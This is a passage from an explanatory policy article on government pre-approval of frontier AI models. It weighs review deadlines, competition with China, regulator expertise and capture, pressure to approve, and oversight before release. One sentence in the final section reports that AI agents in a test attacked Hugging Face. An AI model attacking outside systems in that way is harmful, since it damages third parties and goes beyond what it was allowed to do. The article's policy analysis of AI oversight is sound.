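But even a few months would be a long time in this industry. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. If each had needed its own 30-day review, officials might have had several reviews open at once for a single company. A law could reduce the number of reviews by covering only models that exceed a capability threshold or differ substantially from one already approved. It could also require the agency to decide by a deadline.

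Competition with China is a harder objection to dismiss. Amodei estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If a 90-day wait delayed progress by 90 days, it would use up half of a six-month lead or a quarter of a 12-month one. The actual delay should be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited. Amodei also wants stricter export controls on chips, so that American companies have time to move more carefully. His argument for waiting therefore depends partly on a separate policy that Congress might not adopt or the government might fail to enforce.

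### Expertise and capture

The value of an approval depends on how well the reviewer understands the model. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, and the Department of Energy runs laboratories with powerful computers and long experience of classified work. A new AI department would have to compete for staff with companies that pay far more. Licensed private testers could supply the missing expertise, but if developers chose and paid them, this would create the same conflict of interest that weakens the White House accord.

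A reviewer can approve something it doesn't understand. When the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, it had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and important officials did not know how much power a new flight-control system had. That system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. An AI regulator would need the right to run its own tests and see failed results, because a developer's summary may leave out the most important information.

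Capture can also happen when large companies help write rules that smaller ones cannot afford to follow. According to Freedom Bunker, the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam told Amodei's readers that rules for wealthy laboratories would let those laboratories "close the club". Most start-ups would never train a model large enough to need approval. But a company trying to become a frontier developer would face the full cost of approval just as it began to compete, so public funding for its tests might be worthwhile.

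Le Pogam's more important objection is that Amodei pays little attention to controlling the officials who would hold this power. A president could use a halt order to punish a company that had criticised him or help one that supported him. Requiring officials to publish their reasons and letting companies appeal quickly to a court would make this harder. Anthropic's October draft has a high threshold, but it at least involves a judge.

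### Pressure to approve

Reviewers can also find it hard to refuse approval. Anthropic's market value was about $1.3 trillion in early December, so a 1 percent fall would cost investors about $13 billion. Officials who delayed a release would hear from shareholders and customers immediately, but people might never know that the delay had protected them.

Deadlines can add to that pressure. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its review deadlines were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs it approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but the concern is reasonable, because an agency facing a deadline may accept weaker evidence than it would if it had more time.

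Congress could allow a single extension if the agency explained what it still needed to test. Congress should also specify that a missed deadline does not count as approval for the most dangerous models. Companies would object that they might wait indefinitely, but a court could order the agency to decide.

### Risks before release

Approval at release would have missed some of the most serious incidents of 2026, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test. Thieves could also steal a model's weights before the company decides whether to release it, and employees could use an unreleased model to build a more dangerous successor.

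The Sanders–Casar bill would address this by requiring plans before development. Amodei's proposals would require risk assessments before training and a wait before a new model could be used to help with AI research. Both the bill and the proposals would let outsiders object earlier than the June order or the proposed AI Safety Board would.

However, a regulator cannot test a model before training and can only estimate what it will be able to do. The regulator can check whether the computers are secure, whether staff can shut down an experiment and what the company will do if the model becomes more capable than expected. But a single approval at this stage would have to rely heavily on predictions, so the regulator would need to review the model again during training and once more before the company gave the finished model access to its own systems.
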